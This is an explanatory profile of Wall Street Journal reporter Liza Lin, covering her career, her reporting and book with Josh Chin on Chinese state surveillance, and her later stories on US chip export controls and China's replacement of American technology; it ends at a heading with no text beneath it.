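# Liza Lin: career and reporting on Chinese technology

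## Who is Liza Lin, and how did a business reporter come to cover Chinese technology?

Liza Lin is a journalist who covers Chinese technology for The Wall Street Journal. She started at Bloomberg and has reported for the Journal from Shanghai and then Singapore. Her best-known work is on state surveillance in China, where the government uses cameras, phones, biometric records and software to collect and analyse data about the people it rules. She did much of that reporting with a Journal colleague, Josh Chin, and they wrote a book on the subject, *Surveillance State* (2022).

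Her work also has readers in Congress. Senate and House committees have cited stories by Lin and two colleagues about China's drive to replace American technology, according to the National Press Foundation, a US non-profit that trains journalists and gives prizes. Individual members of Congress have used the same stories to argue for tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of certain technology to certain buyers or countries. The foundation listed these citations when it announced a prize for the series, so it had good reason to emphasize them, and they don't show that the stories changed the law.

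### Bloomberg, Shanghai, Singapore

Lin spent nine years at Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Television, according to *Liza Lin*, an author page from the book's publisher, Pan Macmillan. She worked in both Singapore and China. Her biographies contain almost nothing else about those years and don't name any company or industry she covered. It is fair to call her a business reporter in this period because Bloomberg mostly covers business, but that description is based on her employer, not on known stories.

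In an interview in autumn 2025, Zoe Beketova, a science-writing student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked Lin why she became a journalist. Lin answered that policymakers miss a good deal about society, either because they are too far from the ground or because vested interests surround them.

The biographies don't date Lin's moves, but they give lengths of time that allow rough estimates. In September 2022, ChinaFile (2022), an online magazine published by the Asia Society in New York, said Lin had covered the region for almost 15 years, eight of them in Shanghai. That puts her start in late 2007 or early 2008 and, after nine years at Bloomberg, her move to the Journal in late 2016 or early 2017. In the autumn 2025 interview, Lin said she had been trying to report on China from outside the country for the past six years, so she left Shanghai in about 2019. If she had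 been there for eight years, she arrived in about 2011.

On that timeline, she would have worked for Bloomberg for three or four years in Singapore and five or six in Shanghai, then for the Journal for two or three years in Shanghai before returning to Singapore. These figures are inferences that assume Bloomberg was her first job in the region, Singapore came before China, and her eight years in Shanghai were continuous. "Six years" may also be rounded, as figures given in conversation often are.

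Two details suggest that Lin was working at the Journal in 2017. In June 2018 she shared a prize for a Journal series on surveillance, and that prize normally goes to work from the year before. She also told Beketova that she was looking into China's digital surveillance "about eight years ago", which means about 2017. Neither detail narrows down the month she was hired.

The date of her departure from Shanghai needs more care, because China expelled many American correspondents in 2020. In February it revoked the press credentials of three Journal reporters, Josh Chin, Chao Deng and Philip Wen, over the headline of an opinion column that none of them had written. In March, in retaliation for US limits on Chinese state media, it ordered out American reporters for the Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post whose credentials were due to expire that year. The following year, Investigative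 Reporters and Editors, an American journalists' association, honoured Chin, Deng, Wen and Chris Buckley of The New York Times for work that had brought retaliation from the Chinese government (*Don Bolles Medal awarded for courageous China reporting*, 2021).

Lin appears to have moved to Singapore before the expulsions, based on approximate dates, and her biographies give no reason for the move. She told Beketova that the worst a foreign correspondent like her could expect was a ban on entering the country, but she spoke of this as a risk, not as something that had happened to her.

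### From venture capital to chips

Lin's first recorded technology beat was at the Journal in Shanghai, where she covered subjects from venture capital to artificial intelligence, according to a National Press Foundation biography. Once she was in Singapore, Pan Macmillan introduced her to the book's readers as the Journal's reporter on data use and privacy. When the foundation wrote its biography, which mentions a talk she gave in June 2024, she was covering the internet, semiconductors and foreign businesses, mostly in relation to China. In April 2025 the Knight Science Journalism Program, a fellowship program at MIT, listed her as technology reporter and editor for China, covering mainly the US-China technology rivalry, supply chains and semiconductors.

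The biographies don't explain how Lin moved from business news to technology, but her Shanghai beat suggests a route through venture capital, the financing of young companies. A reporter covering venture capital in Shanghai in 2017 would soon have met firms selling facial recognition software, which matches a face in an image to a stored identity and which the Chinese police were keen to use. Her later turn towards chips also fits the news, since the United States sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. This is a reconstruction, and Lin may remember it differently.

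Beketova credits her with nearly two decades of covering Chinese technology. Based on the dates above, that is about right for her time in the region but too long for her technology coverage, for which the record starts in about 2017. Lin told Beketova that as a rookie she wondered how other journalists broke so many stories, and that it took her several years to learn that the answer was to stay on one beat. Time helps because someone who managed a single division when a reporter first met them may, eight years later, hold a senior post and know far more.

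### The prizes, and who won them

Lin shared her best-known prize, a Gerald Loeb Award for business journalism, with twelve other people. UCLA Anderson (2018), the business school that runs the awards, lists Josh Chin first and Lin second among the winners of that year's international award, given for the Journal series "China's Surveillance State". ChinaFile's *Josh Chin* (2022) credits Chin with leading the team.

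The Journal's staff was a finalist for the 2021 Pulitzer Prize in international reporting, for a portrait of Xi Jinping, China's leader, and his growing control of the state, the economy and politics. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces the entry, which consists of seven stories from the last months of 2020. Lin has a byline on three of them, including one she wrote alone. BuzzFeed News won the prize for an investigation that used satellite images to identify where China was detaining Muslims.

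The story Lin wrote alone, published on 30 December 2020, describes a campaign to make young Chinese more patriotic. Much of it concerns *Year Hare Affair*, an online cartoon in which rabbits stand for China and a cigar-chewing eagle for the United States. An illustrator launched it in 2015 without government involvement. It drew at least 100 million views in its first season, and the Communist Youth League, the military and the party committee that oversees the police later co-produced episodes. Lin also reported that a new high school politics textbook mentions Xi at least 46 times and Mao Zedong 16 times, and that three teachers described pressure to give poor marks to essays that took unapproved positions.

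The evidence in the story on whether the campaign changes minds is mixed. One teacher said her students recognise propaganda and often sigh or pull faces at political texts. But Lin also cited a study by Shanxi University researchers, based on an online survey of more than 580 teenagers, in which over 90% chose words such as "lucky" and "satisfied" to describe growing up in China. I would give the survey limited weight because teenagers have good reason to be careful with such answers.

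Lin wrote the second story, from October 2020, with Chao Deng, one of the three reporters who had lost their credentials in February. It covers the online attacks on Fang Fang, a writer who kept a public diary of the Covid-19 lockdown in Wuhan. Accounts linked to the state and the party posted some of the most popular videos against her on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which drew a total of more than 42 million views. Staff at ByteDance, Douyin's owner, told the reporters that officials often asked them to promote certain content. The company did not respond to a request for comment. Researchers quoted in the story said that government accounts or bots sometimes join such attacks, but that their exact role is hard to determine.

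The third, with Eva Xiao and Jonathan Cheng, is about Xi's effort to fold China's ethnic minorities into a single national identity. The reporters used procurement records (an agency's published tenders and contracts) to find that police in Tibet had ordered an upgrade to their surveillance and investigation systems from Founder International, a Beijing technology firm. The public version of the contract gave few details about what the system did, so the reporters checked Founder's contracts with other police departments for the same system. They found that it could sift bank, social media and phone data to profile a person's habits and social circle. Founder did not respond to the reporters.

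Lin received both a fellowship and an award from the National Press Foundation, though biographies differ over which she received. The fellowship was a four-day training course on trade reporting in Singapore in July 2023, and *NPF Selects 24 Journalists for 2023 International Trade Fellowship in Singapore* (2023) lists her as a participant. The award was the 2024 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade, which went to the Journal for the series by Lin, Raffaele Huang and Stu Woo on China's replacement of American technology. Lin collected it in February 2025. The Hinrich Foundation sponsors both programmes, and the National Press Foundation stated that none of its staff who worked on the fellowship helped judge the award.

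ChinaFile also mentions many awards from the Society of Publishers in Asia and the New York Press Club, but gives no year or story for any of them. Lin is not named among the press club's winners in New York Press Club's *Bloomberg News Expose of Kushner Real Estate Holdings Wins Gold Keyboard* (2018) or in the list from the New York Press Club (2019). She could still have won in another year, or shared an award that the club credited to a newspaper's staff without naming anyone. Lin is also a former Fulbright scholar, under the US government's international exchange programme, but her biographies leave out when and where she studied.

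### MIT and the present post

The Knight fellowship went to Lin individually, unlike the Loeb and Hinrich awards. The programme chose ten journalists for the 2025–26 academic year and one more for the autumn term, from almost 400 applicants. Fellows study at MIT and other universities around Boston, attend seminars and workshops, and pursue their own research projects. Lin used the time to learn more about China's technological development, including biotechnology and generative AI.

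The most recent source for Lin's position is Beketova's interview, published in February 2026, when Lin was a technology reporter for the Journal, based in Singapore and spending a fellowship year at MIT. The fellowship year has since ended, and her post after it is unconfirmed.

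## What did Lin and Josh Chin find out about state surveillance in China?

Josh Chin covered Chinese politics and technology for the Journal for more than a decade. He was deputy chief of its China bureau when *Surveillance State* came out in September 2022, according to ChinaFile. He worked in Beijing until the expulsions of 2020. He and Lin led the 2017 series that grew into the book.

### The 2017 series

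The series started with Lin's work on start-ups. In an interview with the business magazine The Wire China, published as Barboza (2022), *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance State*, she said a great deal of money was going into AI in 2017, especially into facial recognition. SenseTime, one of the companies raising that money, invited the two reporters to its office, where a wall-sized screen showed the street outside. Software drew a box around every passing pedestrian, car and bicycle and added a label such as "red shirt" or "green Toyota". SenseTime's staff said social media companies were buying the technology, then mentioned that police forces were also buying it to catch suspects in cities such as Chongqing and Hangzhou.

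Chin and Lin published their story on facial recognition in June 2017. Madan's *China's State Is Reading Its Citizens' Faces* reproduces the opening, which describes Gan Liping, a 31-year-old who tried to cycle across a street before the light turned red. Her face appeared at once on two screens above the road. Cameras had caught her at the same crossing before, so the system could match the two images.

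According to Goldkorn (2017), in *China's 170 million surveillance cameras know your face*, the story reported that China had 170 million surveillance cameras and was expected to add another 450 million by 2020. That would have made about 620 million, but in 2022 Lin gave a total of more than 400 million. The forecast was probably too high, unless the two figures cover different kinds of camera.

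Police could get data from companies as well as cameras. The Journal reported that Alibaba, the e-commerce company, had a police outpost on its campus, where officers could ask for customers' data. In the passage that China Economic Review quotes, a former employee recalled handing over a user's identity after police asked who had posted content related to terrorism. Lin later told Barboza that such requests are easy to make because a senior police officer can approve the warrant, whereas in the United States she would expect a judge to do it.

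Lin also worked on the Journal's story *China Snares Innocent and Guilty Alike to Build World’s Biggest DNA Database* (2017), and took photographs for it at a school in Qianwei, a county in Sichuan province. That year the Qianwei police had gone into schools, from kindergartens up, and told hundreds of boys to spit into small plastic boxes. They were trying to solve the murder of two shopkeepers nine years earlier. They had considered testing all 130,000 people in one town but worried about the cost and the public's reaction. Because relatives share DNA, one sample from each clan could point to the killer's family, and most clans had a child at school. The police told the public they were looking for trafficked children. They later reported that the samples had led them to the killer, who confessed.

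In her interview with Beketova, Lin described checking a story like this at a school in Sichuan that she didn't name. She and a colleague didn't want to question children as they came out, since minors might give them wrong information, so they asked parents who stopped with pupils at a noodle stand or convenience store. If the school was in Qianwei, pupils were also sources, because the published story quotes them. One teenager said that neither the teachers nor the police had told his class what the boxes were for.

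The rest of the DNA story relies largely on police documents, including papers from a national police conference on DNA. China's database held 54 million profiles, and the police wanted 100 million by 2020. The FBI's database held 13 million profiles of convicted people and nearly three million of people under arrest. Chinese police were taking samples from people who had forgotten their identity cards or written blogs critical of the state. In the Ningxia region, police went door to door and said they were conducting a census.

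The conference papers also cast doubt on how useful this was. Police in Daqing, an oil town in the north-east, had collected 340,000 profiles, which helped solve 136 crimes, or one for every 2,500 profiles. That figure is credible because the police had no reason to make their own programme look weak. In Chongqing, some officers refused to give samples because they felt the force was treating them like criminals.

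Lin's role in the reporting from Xinjiang, the region in China's far west where the mostly Muslim Uyghurs live, is less clear. Chin made the first trip in late 2017 with Clément Bürge, a video journalist. They hired a car and drove in from the neighbouring province because they thought police might pick them up at an airport. When they got lost on a dirt road in the desert, armed police boxed them in and explained that cameras had spotted the car and sent an alert. BuzzFeed News was the first to report the link between the surveillance and the region's "re-education" camps, as Chin acknowledged to Barboza.

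### Tracing the equipment to America

The DNA story contains an early example of the method Lin used for her best-known investigation. Purchase records showed that police laboratories in Xinjiang and elsewhere had bought DNA sequencers from Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company. Thermo Fisher told the Journal it was confident that it could protect privacy while meeting governments' security needs. In marketing quoted in The Strategist's *Genomic surveillance*, the company boasted that it had "already helped to build the world’s largest DNA database".

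Lin began her wider search for American suppliers after the Journal's first stories on surveillance, when researchers in the field told her that much of the equipment came from Silicon Valley. She told Beketova that at that point she had only someone's word for it. To check, she went through hundreds of procurement records, which often specified each item's brand and technical details.

The contracts specified hard drives from Seagate or Western Digital to store video, and particular Intel or Nvidia chips to analyse it. Those two American drive makers and Toshiba of Japan made most of the world's low-end drives, so it isn't surprising that police systems contained them. The use of American chips is more significant. Lin said in The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, the transcript of a 2022 podcast, that Chinese firms often bought Nvidia or Intel chips for facial recognition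 because no Chinese chip was powerful enough.

A contract shows what a police force wanted to buy, but not whether the manufacturer sold to the police directly or knew who the customer was. Lin and Chin therefore also looked at the Chinese companies between manufacturers and police. In November 2018 a government-backed industry association had singled out 37 firms for outstanding contributions to surveillance. Of these, 17 had publicly disclosed financing, commercial or supply-chain ties to American technology companies, according to the Journal text quoted by the financial blog ZeroHedge in Durden (2019), *Here Are More US Tech Giants Propping Up China’s Vast Surveillance State*. The true number may be higher, since the count includes only disclosed ties. Smaller firms that the association didn't single out may have had fewer American partners.

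Lin and Chin published the results on 26 November 2019 in *U.S. Tech Companies Prop Up China's Vast Surveillance Network*. The Hill summarised the findings and collected some of the replies in *US tech companies behind much of China's massive surveillance industry*.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise owned 49% of New H3C, a Chinese company whose network switches went to Aksu, a city in Xinjiang. Satellite images suggest that Aksu had several internment camps. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that it did not control New H3C, had not known of the sales and was looking into them.

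Seagate and Western Digital had sold drives to Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance equipment. A month before the story, the US government had put Hikvision on its Entity List, which covers organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Hikvision told the Journal that it had worked in Xinjiang, including on one "education and training center". Both drive makers said they obeyed the law and were monitoring the situation. Western Digital added that it did not sell to the Chinese government.

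Intel had given seed money, chips and technical help to NetPosa, a Chinese firm whose customers included police departments in dozens of cities. Intel answered that its processors are general-purpose products resold by many distributors, and that it can't always know what customers do with them. This defence is reasonable for chips that pass through several resellers but poor for NetPosa, because an investor that also supplies technical help can be expected to know the company's business.

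SenseTime, whose office had given Lin and Chin their first story, also had American investors before it listed on the stock market. Lin told The China Project that they included Fidelity, Silver Lake, Qualcomm and IDG.

### The book and its two halves

Lin and Chin divided *Surveillance State* by subject. Chin wrote about Xinjiang, Uganda, New York and most of the elite politics, while Lin wrote about Hangzhou and the Chinese and American technology companies. They split some other chapters, including the one on privacy. Lin told The China Project that she covered supply chains because she had "always been a corporate reporter".

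The book begins and ends with Tahir Hamut Izgil, a Uyghur poet and film-maker who escaped to the United States. Before he left, police took his and his wife's fingerprints and blood, recorded their voices as they read from a newspaper, and scanned their faces in three dimensions. Hardly any other witness could speak freely. In *The State of Surveillance in China* (Chan, 2022), Lin told the researcher Joyce Chan that she and Chin interviewed the family repeatedly and used only details the family consistently agreed on. The family could still have agreed on a mistake, but the reporters also visited Izgil's neighbourhood, and he had brought out of China a copy of the form police used to record how often Uyghurs prayed and whom they knew abroad.

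In his other chapters, Chin follows the technology out of China and looks at its use in America. In Uganda, Huawei gave President Yoweri Museveni a few cameras in 2015 as a sample. When a popular singer, Bobi Wine, became a threat to him, Museveni had his security chief look for a larger system. A Canadian company also bid, but China's ambassador helped Huawei's case, and a Ugandan police delegation visited both Huawei and the Chinese police ministry shortly before the deal. In New York, Chin followed Kaitlin Jackson, a public defender whose client was charged with stealing socks after facial recognition software picked him out.

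The privacy chapter describes how Chin changed his mind about Chinese attitudes to privacy. Qihoo, an internet company, sold home security cameras and streamed their footage on a public website by default. Chin first took the site as proof that Chinese people didn't care about privacy. Then a woman wrote a post attacking the site, with examples that included footage of girls in dance classes, and the outcry forced Qihoo to close it.

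### Lin in Hangzhou

Hangzhou, a wealthy city near Shanghai, is home to Alibaba and Hikvision. Lin went there to see what residents gained from the kind of surveillance system that police used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. She and Chin had at first assumed that all state surveillance was harmful, but in Hangzhou she found people who disagreed.

Much of the benefit was in traffic. Hangzhou combined video from cameras at junctions with location data from cars, and adjusted the lights to keep busy roads moving. The cameras also alerted traffic police to accidents. Lin told CBS News in *China's buildup of the surveillance state* that Hangzhou went from China's fifth most congested city to 57th in a couple of years. The traffic system probably wasn't the only cause. Hangzhou's ranking could also have changed because traffic got worse in other cities. New underground lines may have taken cars off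 the road too, as Lin described the city's underground railway as immature in the years of the worst jams.

In Lin's most striking case, a woman fell into a river on the edge of the city. Someone nearby pulled her out, but she needed treatment to drain her lungs. The ambulance driver switched on a device that linked the vehicle to the traffic system. Cameras then recognised its number plate, and each light on the way to the hospital turned green. Lin, who spoke to the woman's son, said the journey took half the time it otherwise would have.

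The "half" can only be an estimate, since nobody drove the same route without the system. The case also proves less about surveillance than it first seems to, because cities elsewhere turn lights green for ambulances using a transmitter in the vehicle, without identifying anyone else on the road. Hangzhou does show that a government can provide a service people value through the same network that lets its police follow them, which gives residents a reason to welcome the cameras.

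Lin's second case started with a state media report that a new facial recognition system at a housing compound in Hangzhou was helping to find lost children and elderly people with dementia. Lin spent a day at the compound asking residents whether they knew a family the system had helped. Then she went to the management office, where a promotional video playing on a loop showed a lost child being found with the system and brought home. When Lin mentioned the report, the woman at the counter said that she was in the video and that the people in it had been acting, to show residents what the system could do.

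Lin told The China Project that in a couple of places she and Chin had found a state media account to be only half true, or had found no evidence for it at all. The book calls surveillance systems that don't match the official claims "Potemkin AI", after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Lin concluded that surveillance doesn't have to work as the Communist Party says it does, as long as people believe it works.

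In the eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and so had to behave as if one always was. Chin felt a similar uncertainty as a reporter. He told Barboza that when police visited a source after an interview, he could never tell whether they had tapped a phone or had a tip from a neighbour. He noticed how much this had weighed on him only when he landed in Tokyo after his expulsion.

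The acted video proves that someone exaggerated what the system had done, but not that anyone in the compound behaved differently as a result. Lin and Chin's evidence for that is mainly their own experience and that of people they interviewed. Chin's encounter in the desert shows that the cameras aren't a bluff everywhere. A mixture may suit the police best, with enough real successes to make the invented ones believable.

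### How readers received the book

An NPR review, which Michigan Public carried in 2022, praised Lin and Chin for avoiding speculation on a subject that invites it, and for examining surveillance in the United States as well as in China. The reviewer, who had also reported from China, saw one large gap, because Lin and Chin did most of their reporting before the pandemic and neither was based in China while the government built its Covid-tracking tools. In Zhengzhou, for example, officials assigned red health codes, which meant quarantine, to hundreds of protesters who had lost their savings in a bank fraud.

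Lin and Chin discussed the pandemic in interviews that autumn. Chin saw the authorities close all but one entrance to his Beijing housing complex before he left, a method he knew from Xinjiang. Lin told Chan that a Chinese activist had predicted in 2017 that Xinjiang's systems would spread to the rest of the country, and that she and Chin had doubted this until it happened during the pandemic. She told Barboza that digital tracking helped while there were few infections to trace, but that once the virus was spreading too fast to track, the government had to lock people in. These are good observations, but they don't replace the on-the-ground reporting that the reviewer found lacking.

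Kaiser Kuo, who hosted the China Project podcast, admired the book and asked Lin and Chin about several objections he expected others to raise. One was that the chapters on America might excuse China by changing the subject. Chin replied that they wanted to give as full a picture as possible, and that American technology was part of it. Another was "techno-Orientalism", the habit of treating Asian societies as naturally drawn to control by machines. Chin answered that the ideas were partly American. Qian Xuesen, the father of China's rocket programme, had read *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener while the FBI confined him to his home in Los Angeles. He later argued in China that the state could engineer society as a system.

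Kuo had a stronger objection to the supplier investigation. He said hard drives and graphics chips are commodities, and nobody can tell whether a given drive will store police video or something harmless. Lin agreed that they were difficult to trace, and had found a newly restricted Nvidia chip for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. But she thought companies could find out much more about their customers than they claimed.

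Peter Lorentzen, an economist at the University of San Francisco who studies governance in China, interviewed Lin and Chin for New Books Network. The episode's introduction calls the book "essential reading", but podcast introductions are usually positive, so this is weaker evidence than the NPR review.

### What later reporting has added

*The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, Zoe Haver's study for the security company Recorded Future, draws heavily on procurement records, the same kind of evidence Lin used. The Associated Press then went further with Kang (2025), *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, and related stories. Its reporters had thousands of procurement records, tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, and interviews with more than 100 people, according to the Business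 & Human Rights Resource Centre.

IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate used Communist Party phrases such as "stability maintenance" and "key persons" in sales pitches, according to the AP text on MarketBeat. In 2019, the year of Lin and Chin's story, Dell advertised a laptop for Chinese police with "all-race recognition", according to The Denver Gazette's version of the AP investigation. This marketing bears directly on the suppliers' defence because it shows that a company knew who its customer was, which a brand name in a contract does not. The four companies told AP that they comply with all relevant laws.

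AP also reported that Intel and Nvidia had helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras, and that Chinese suppliers had since replaced some of the American technology. The investigation won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting. The citation, in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dake Kang, Garance Burke, Byron Tau, Aniruddha Ghosal and Yael Grauer* (2026), also credits the team with tracing the tools back to America, where the US Border Patrol was secretly using them.

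## How does Lin report on Chinese chips and AI from outside China?

The procurement records that led Lin to the American suppliers have become harder to find. She told Beketova that the Chinese government has taken down contracts that were public about a decade ago, because it doesn't want outsiders to know what software or how many cameras it buys.

People in China are harder to reach too. They can be detained for talking to a journalist, and the government tries to find out who has talked and monitors much of the messaging software they might use. Lin said the definition of a state secret is vague and keeps changing, and that in a downturn it can include some economic data. So a source may reveal a state secret without knowing it, and a reporter can't be sure which facts put the source in danger.

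Lin works from Singapore, so she avoids the minders who, by her account, often turn up after a foreign correspondent buys a plane ticket or checks into a hotel in China. Her sources inside the country and Chinese journalists are as exposed as before. The state police call the journalists in for "tea chats" to remind them that they are being watched.

### From a tip to a database

In June 2024 Lin told journalists on a trade-reporting course how she finds stories, according to the National Press Foundation's *Getting the Scoop and the Power of Pure Reporting* (2024). When she starts a new beat, she asks the best people in the field what the media gets wrong or doesn't cover enough. She finds her best sources at the edge of an industry, where people are more willing to share compromising information. She said company scoops come from assistants, never from the chief executive. "Never" must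 be an exaggeration, but an assistant sees much of what the boss sees and has less reason to defend the company's image.

But someone at the edge of an industry may know only part of a story, or know it second-hand, and readers can't judge an unnamed source. Lin told Beketova that reporters are responsible for validating what an unnamed source says, either directly with data or indirectly through other people. Staying on one beat for years, as she advises, also helps, because an experienced reporter knows whom else to ask and which databases to check.

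Some reporters on the course worried about jail or threats at home. Lin suggested they pass a dangerous story to an international network of investigative journalists they trust, even if their own newspaper can't take credit for it.

### American chips at a nuclear-weapons laboratory

Lin got one of her best-known stories from a conversation over drinks. Her source told her that Chinese nuclear-weapons laboratories were buying American chips, a practice US rules had supposedly stopped long before. She and Dan Strumpf, a Journal colleague, then checked the records. *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023) reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics had bought such chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years.

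The academy, based in Sichuan, helped develop China's first hydrogen bomb. The United States put it on the Entity List in 1997, and in 2020 added ten bodies the academy owned or ran and 17 aliases it used. Even so, the academy published tenders, including one in November 2020 for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Small Chinese companies filled most of its orders, and many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a broad field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions.

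Lin and Strumpf also read the academy's research papers. At least 34 from the previous decade mentioned American chips, and nuclear experts told them that at least seven of the papers could be useful for maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six of the seven dealt with inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small fusion reactions similar to those in a thermonuclear weapon. Countries that have given up nuclear tests use the results to refine the computer codes for checking their warheads.

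The tenders and the papers make a strong case together, because the tenders record what the academy ordered and the papers describe scientists using chips of the same kind. It is less clear how much the chips mattered. One of the papers relied on an Nvidia graphics card made for gaming PCs, the academy had bought nothing from the latest generation, and scientists also study laser fusion as a source of energy. The story also didn't show that Intel or Nvidia had broken the law. The academy bought from resellers in China, and many American-designed chips are made overseas, which can put them outside US rules.

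Nvidia replied that the papers involved general-purpose chips found in consumer products, and that no company can monitor where every PC ends up. That answer is fair for gaming cards but poor for the V100, which is a data-centre chip. Four V100s were in the November 2020 tender. Intel said it complies with export rules and its distributors and customers must do the same. The academy did not respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said sellers have to check their buyers but called knowing everyone who ends up with mass-market products "a large undertaking". Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" abroad.

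Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, issued a statement about the story the day it came out. His committee was already examining the bureau's work. The newspaper Nikkei later reviewed more than 900 bidding and contract documents that the laboratory had disclosed since 2022 and found that the laboratory had bought many Western machine tools, according to the Online Journalism Awards, which named the investigation a finalist. If China's main nuclear-weapons laboratory kept publishing what it wanted to buy, the country's withdrawal of records is patchy.

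### Hard drives to Malaysia

Chinese companies can also use American chips without bringing them into China. In June 2025 Lin and Raffaele Huang reported that four engineers had carried hard drives with 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia, where they used rented servers with Nvidia chips. Training an AI model takes a large amount of data and many chips in one place, and US rules kept the best chips out of China. Carrying the drives was also practical, since sending 80 terabytes over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than ten weeks.

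Lin couldn't check a story like this the way she had checked the tip about the laboratory, because private companies that rent servers abroad don't publish tenders.

At the time, US rules required a Chinese company to get a licence to buy advanced chips, even through a subsidiary in another country. This requirement dates from 2023, and the bureau confirmed it in May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned, which an Al Jazeera explainer, *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), described as a loophole.

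The United States has since moved to close it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, covers rented computing anywhere in the world. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. One that had them before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

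*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or about 94 servers with eight chips each. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but it would find it hard to train one large model that way.

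The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final users are. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The licence requirement for rented computing instead exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The bureau will decide applications case by case, so none of this is a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies. The rule could also change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Lawyers may argue for some time about older deals, as Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's position on the legal status of earlier remote access "contestable".

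The rule came 17 months after Lin and Huang's story, and there is no sign that the story prompted it. The more immediate cause was a dispute in Washington over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in about two years. US authorities suspect that many of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the rule. It attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and the rule has made investors and lenders reassess the risks, Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still said that data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). China's foreign ministry condemned the rule as "economic coercion". But Beijing then extended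 a pause on its own curbs on critical mineral exports, and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Meanwhile, the US had loosened its policy on chips sold directly to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, replacing a presumption of refusal. Conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers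 to prevent unauthorised remote access. Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits.

### "Delete America"

While the United States was trying to keep American technology from China, the Chinese government was also trying to replace it. In *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology*, Lin (2024) described Document 79, a Chinese directive issued in September 2022 by the agency that oversees state-owned companies. It orders state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter.

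Lin had to rely on sources for details of the directive, which they said officials and executives could view but not copy. She could use tenders to examine its effects. In 2018 the customs department in Ningbo, an eastern port city, wanted servers from brands such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with Intel processors. Five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. The two tenders are easy to compare because the buyer and the type of product stayed the same. They cover only one department, but Lin also cited a wider Journal review of tenders that found a similar shift.

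Dell's share of the Chinese PC market almost halved in five years, to 8%. Hewlett Packard Enterprise got an estimated 14.1% of its revenue from China in 2018 and 4% in 2023. That year, it announced the sale of its stake in the joint venture that had supplied switches to Aksu.

Some of the figures are too early to be results of Document 79. Yonyou, a Chinese maker of business software, had taken 40% of its market from rivals such as Oracle and SAP by 2021, the year before the directive. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's database market passed half in 2022, when the directive was at most a few months old. These figures are better evidence for the longer campaign that Lin also describes, which gained force after Edward Snowden disclosed American hacking in 2013.

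Lin also reported that some state companies were slow to carry out the campaign because they doubted that Chinese products were stable enough for essential work. A local official recalled that KylinOS, a Chinese operating system, was so slow in 2016 that opening and closing one spreadsheet took an entire day. He compared the latest version to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009. Microsoft declined to comment, and neither the agency behind the directive nor China's cabinet responded.

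The campaign has since extended to AI chips. Cao and Ji (2026) report in *China’s AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* that Beijing effectively barred imports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Washington had cleared for China in July 2025, and then kept out the H200. In April 2026 DeepSeek, maker of China's best-known AI model, announced a move to Huawei chips.

Huawei had been under US sanctions since 2019. Its revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, but its profit more than doubled in 2023, according to a summary of a July 2024 Journal story in IEEE ComSoc's *Despite U.S. sanctions, Huawei has come “roaring back”* (2024). In an email to readers about the story, which Asia Financial quoted, Lin said Huawei had received more than $1 billion in government grants in 2023, roughly four times as much as in 2019. She thought government demand for its products mattered even more. The grants came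 to only about 1% of Huawei's revenue that year, which supports her view. In 2024 Huawei's revenue grew by 22%, to 860 billion yuan ($118 billion), according to Lim (2025) in Fortune.

### Questions a chatbot must refuse

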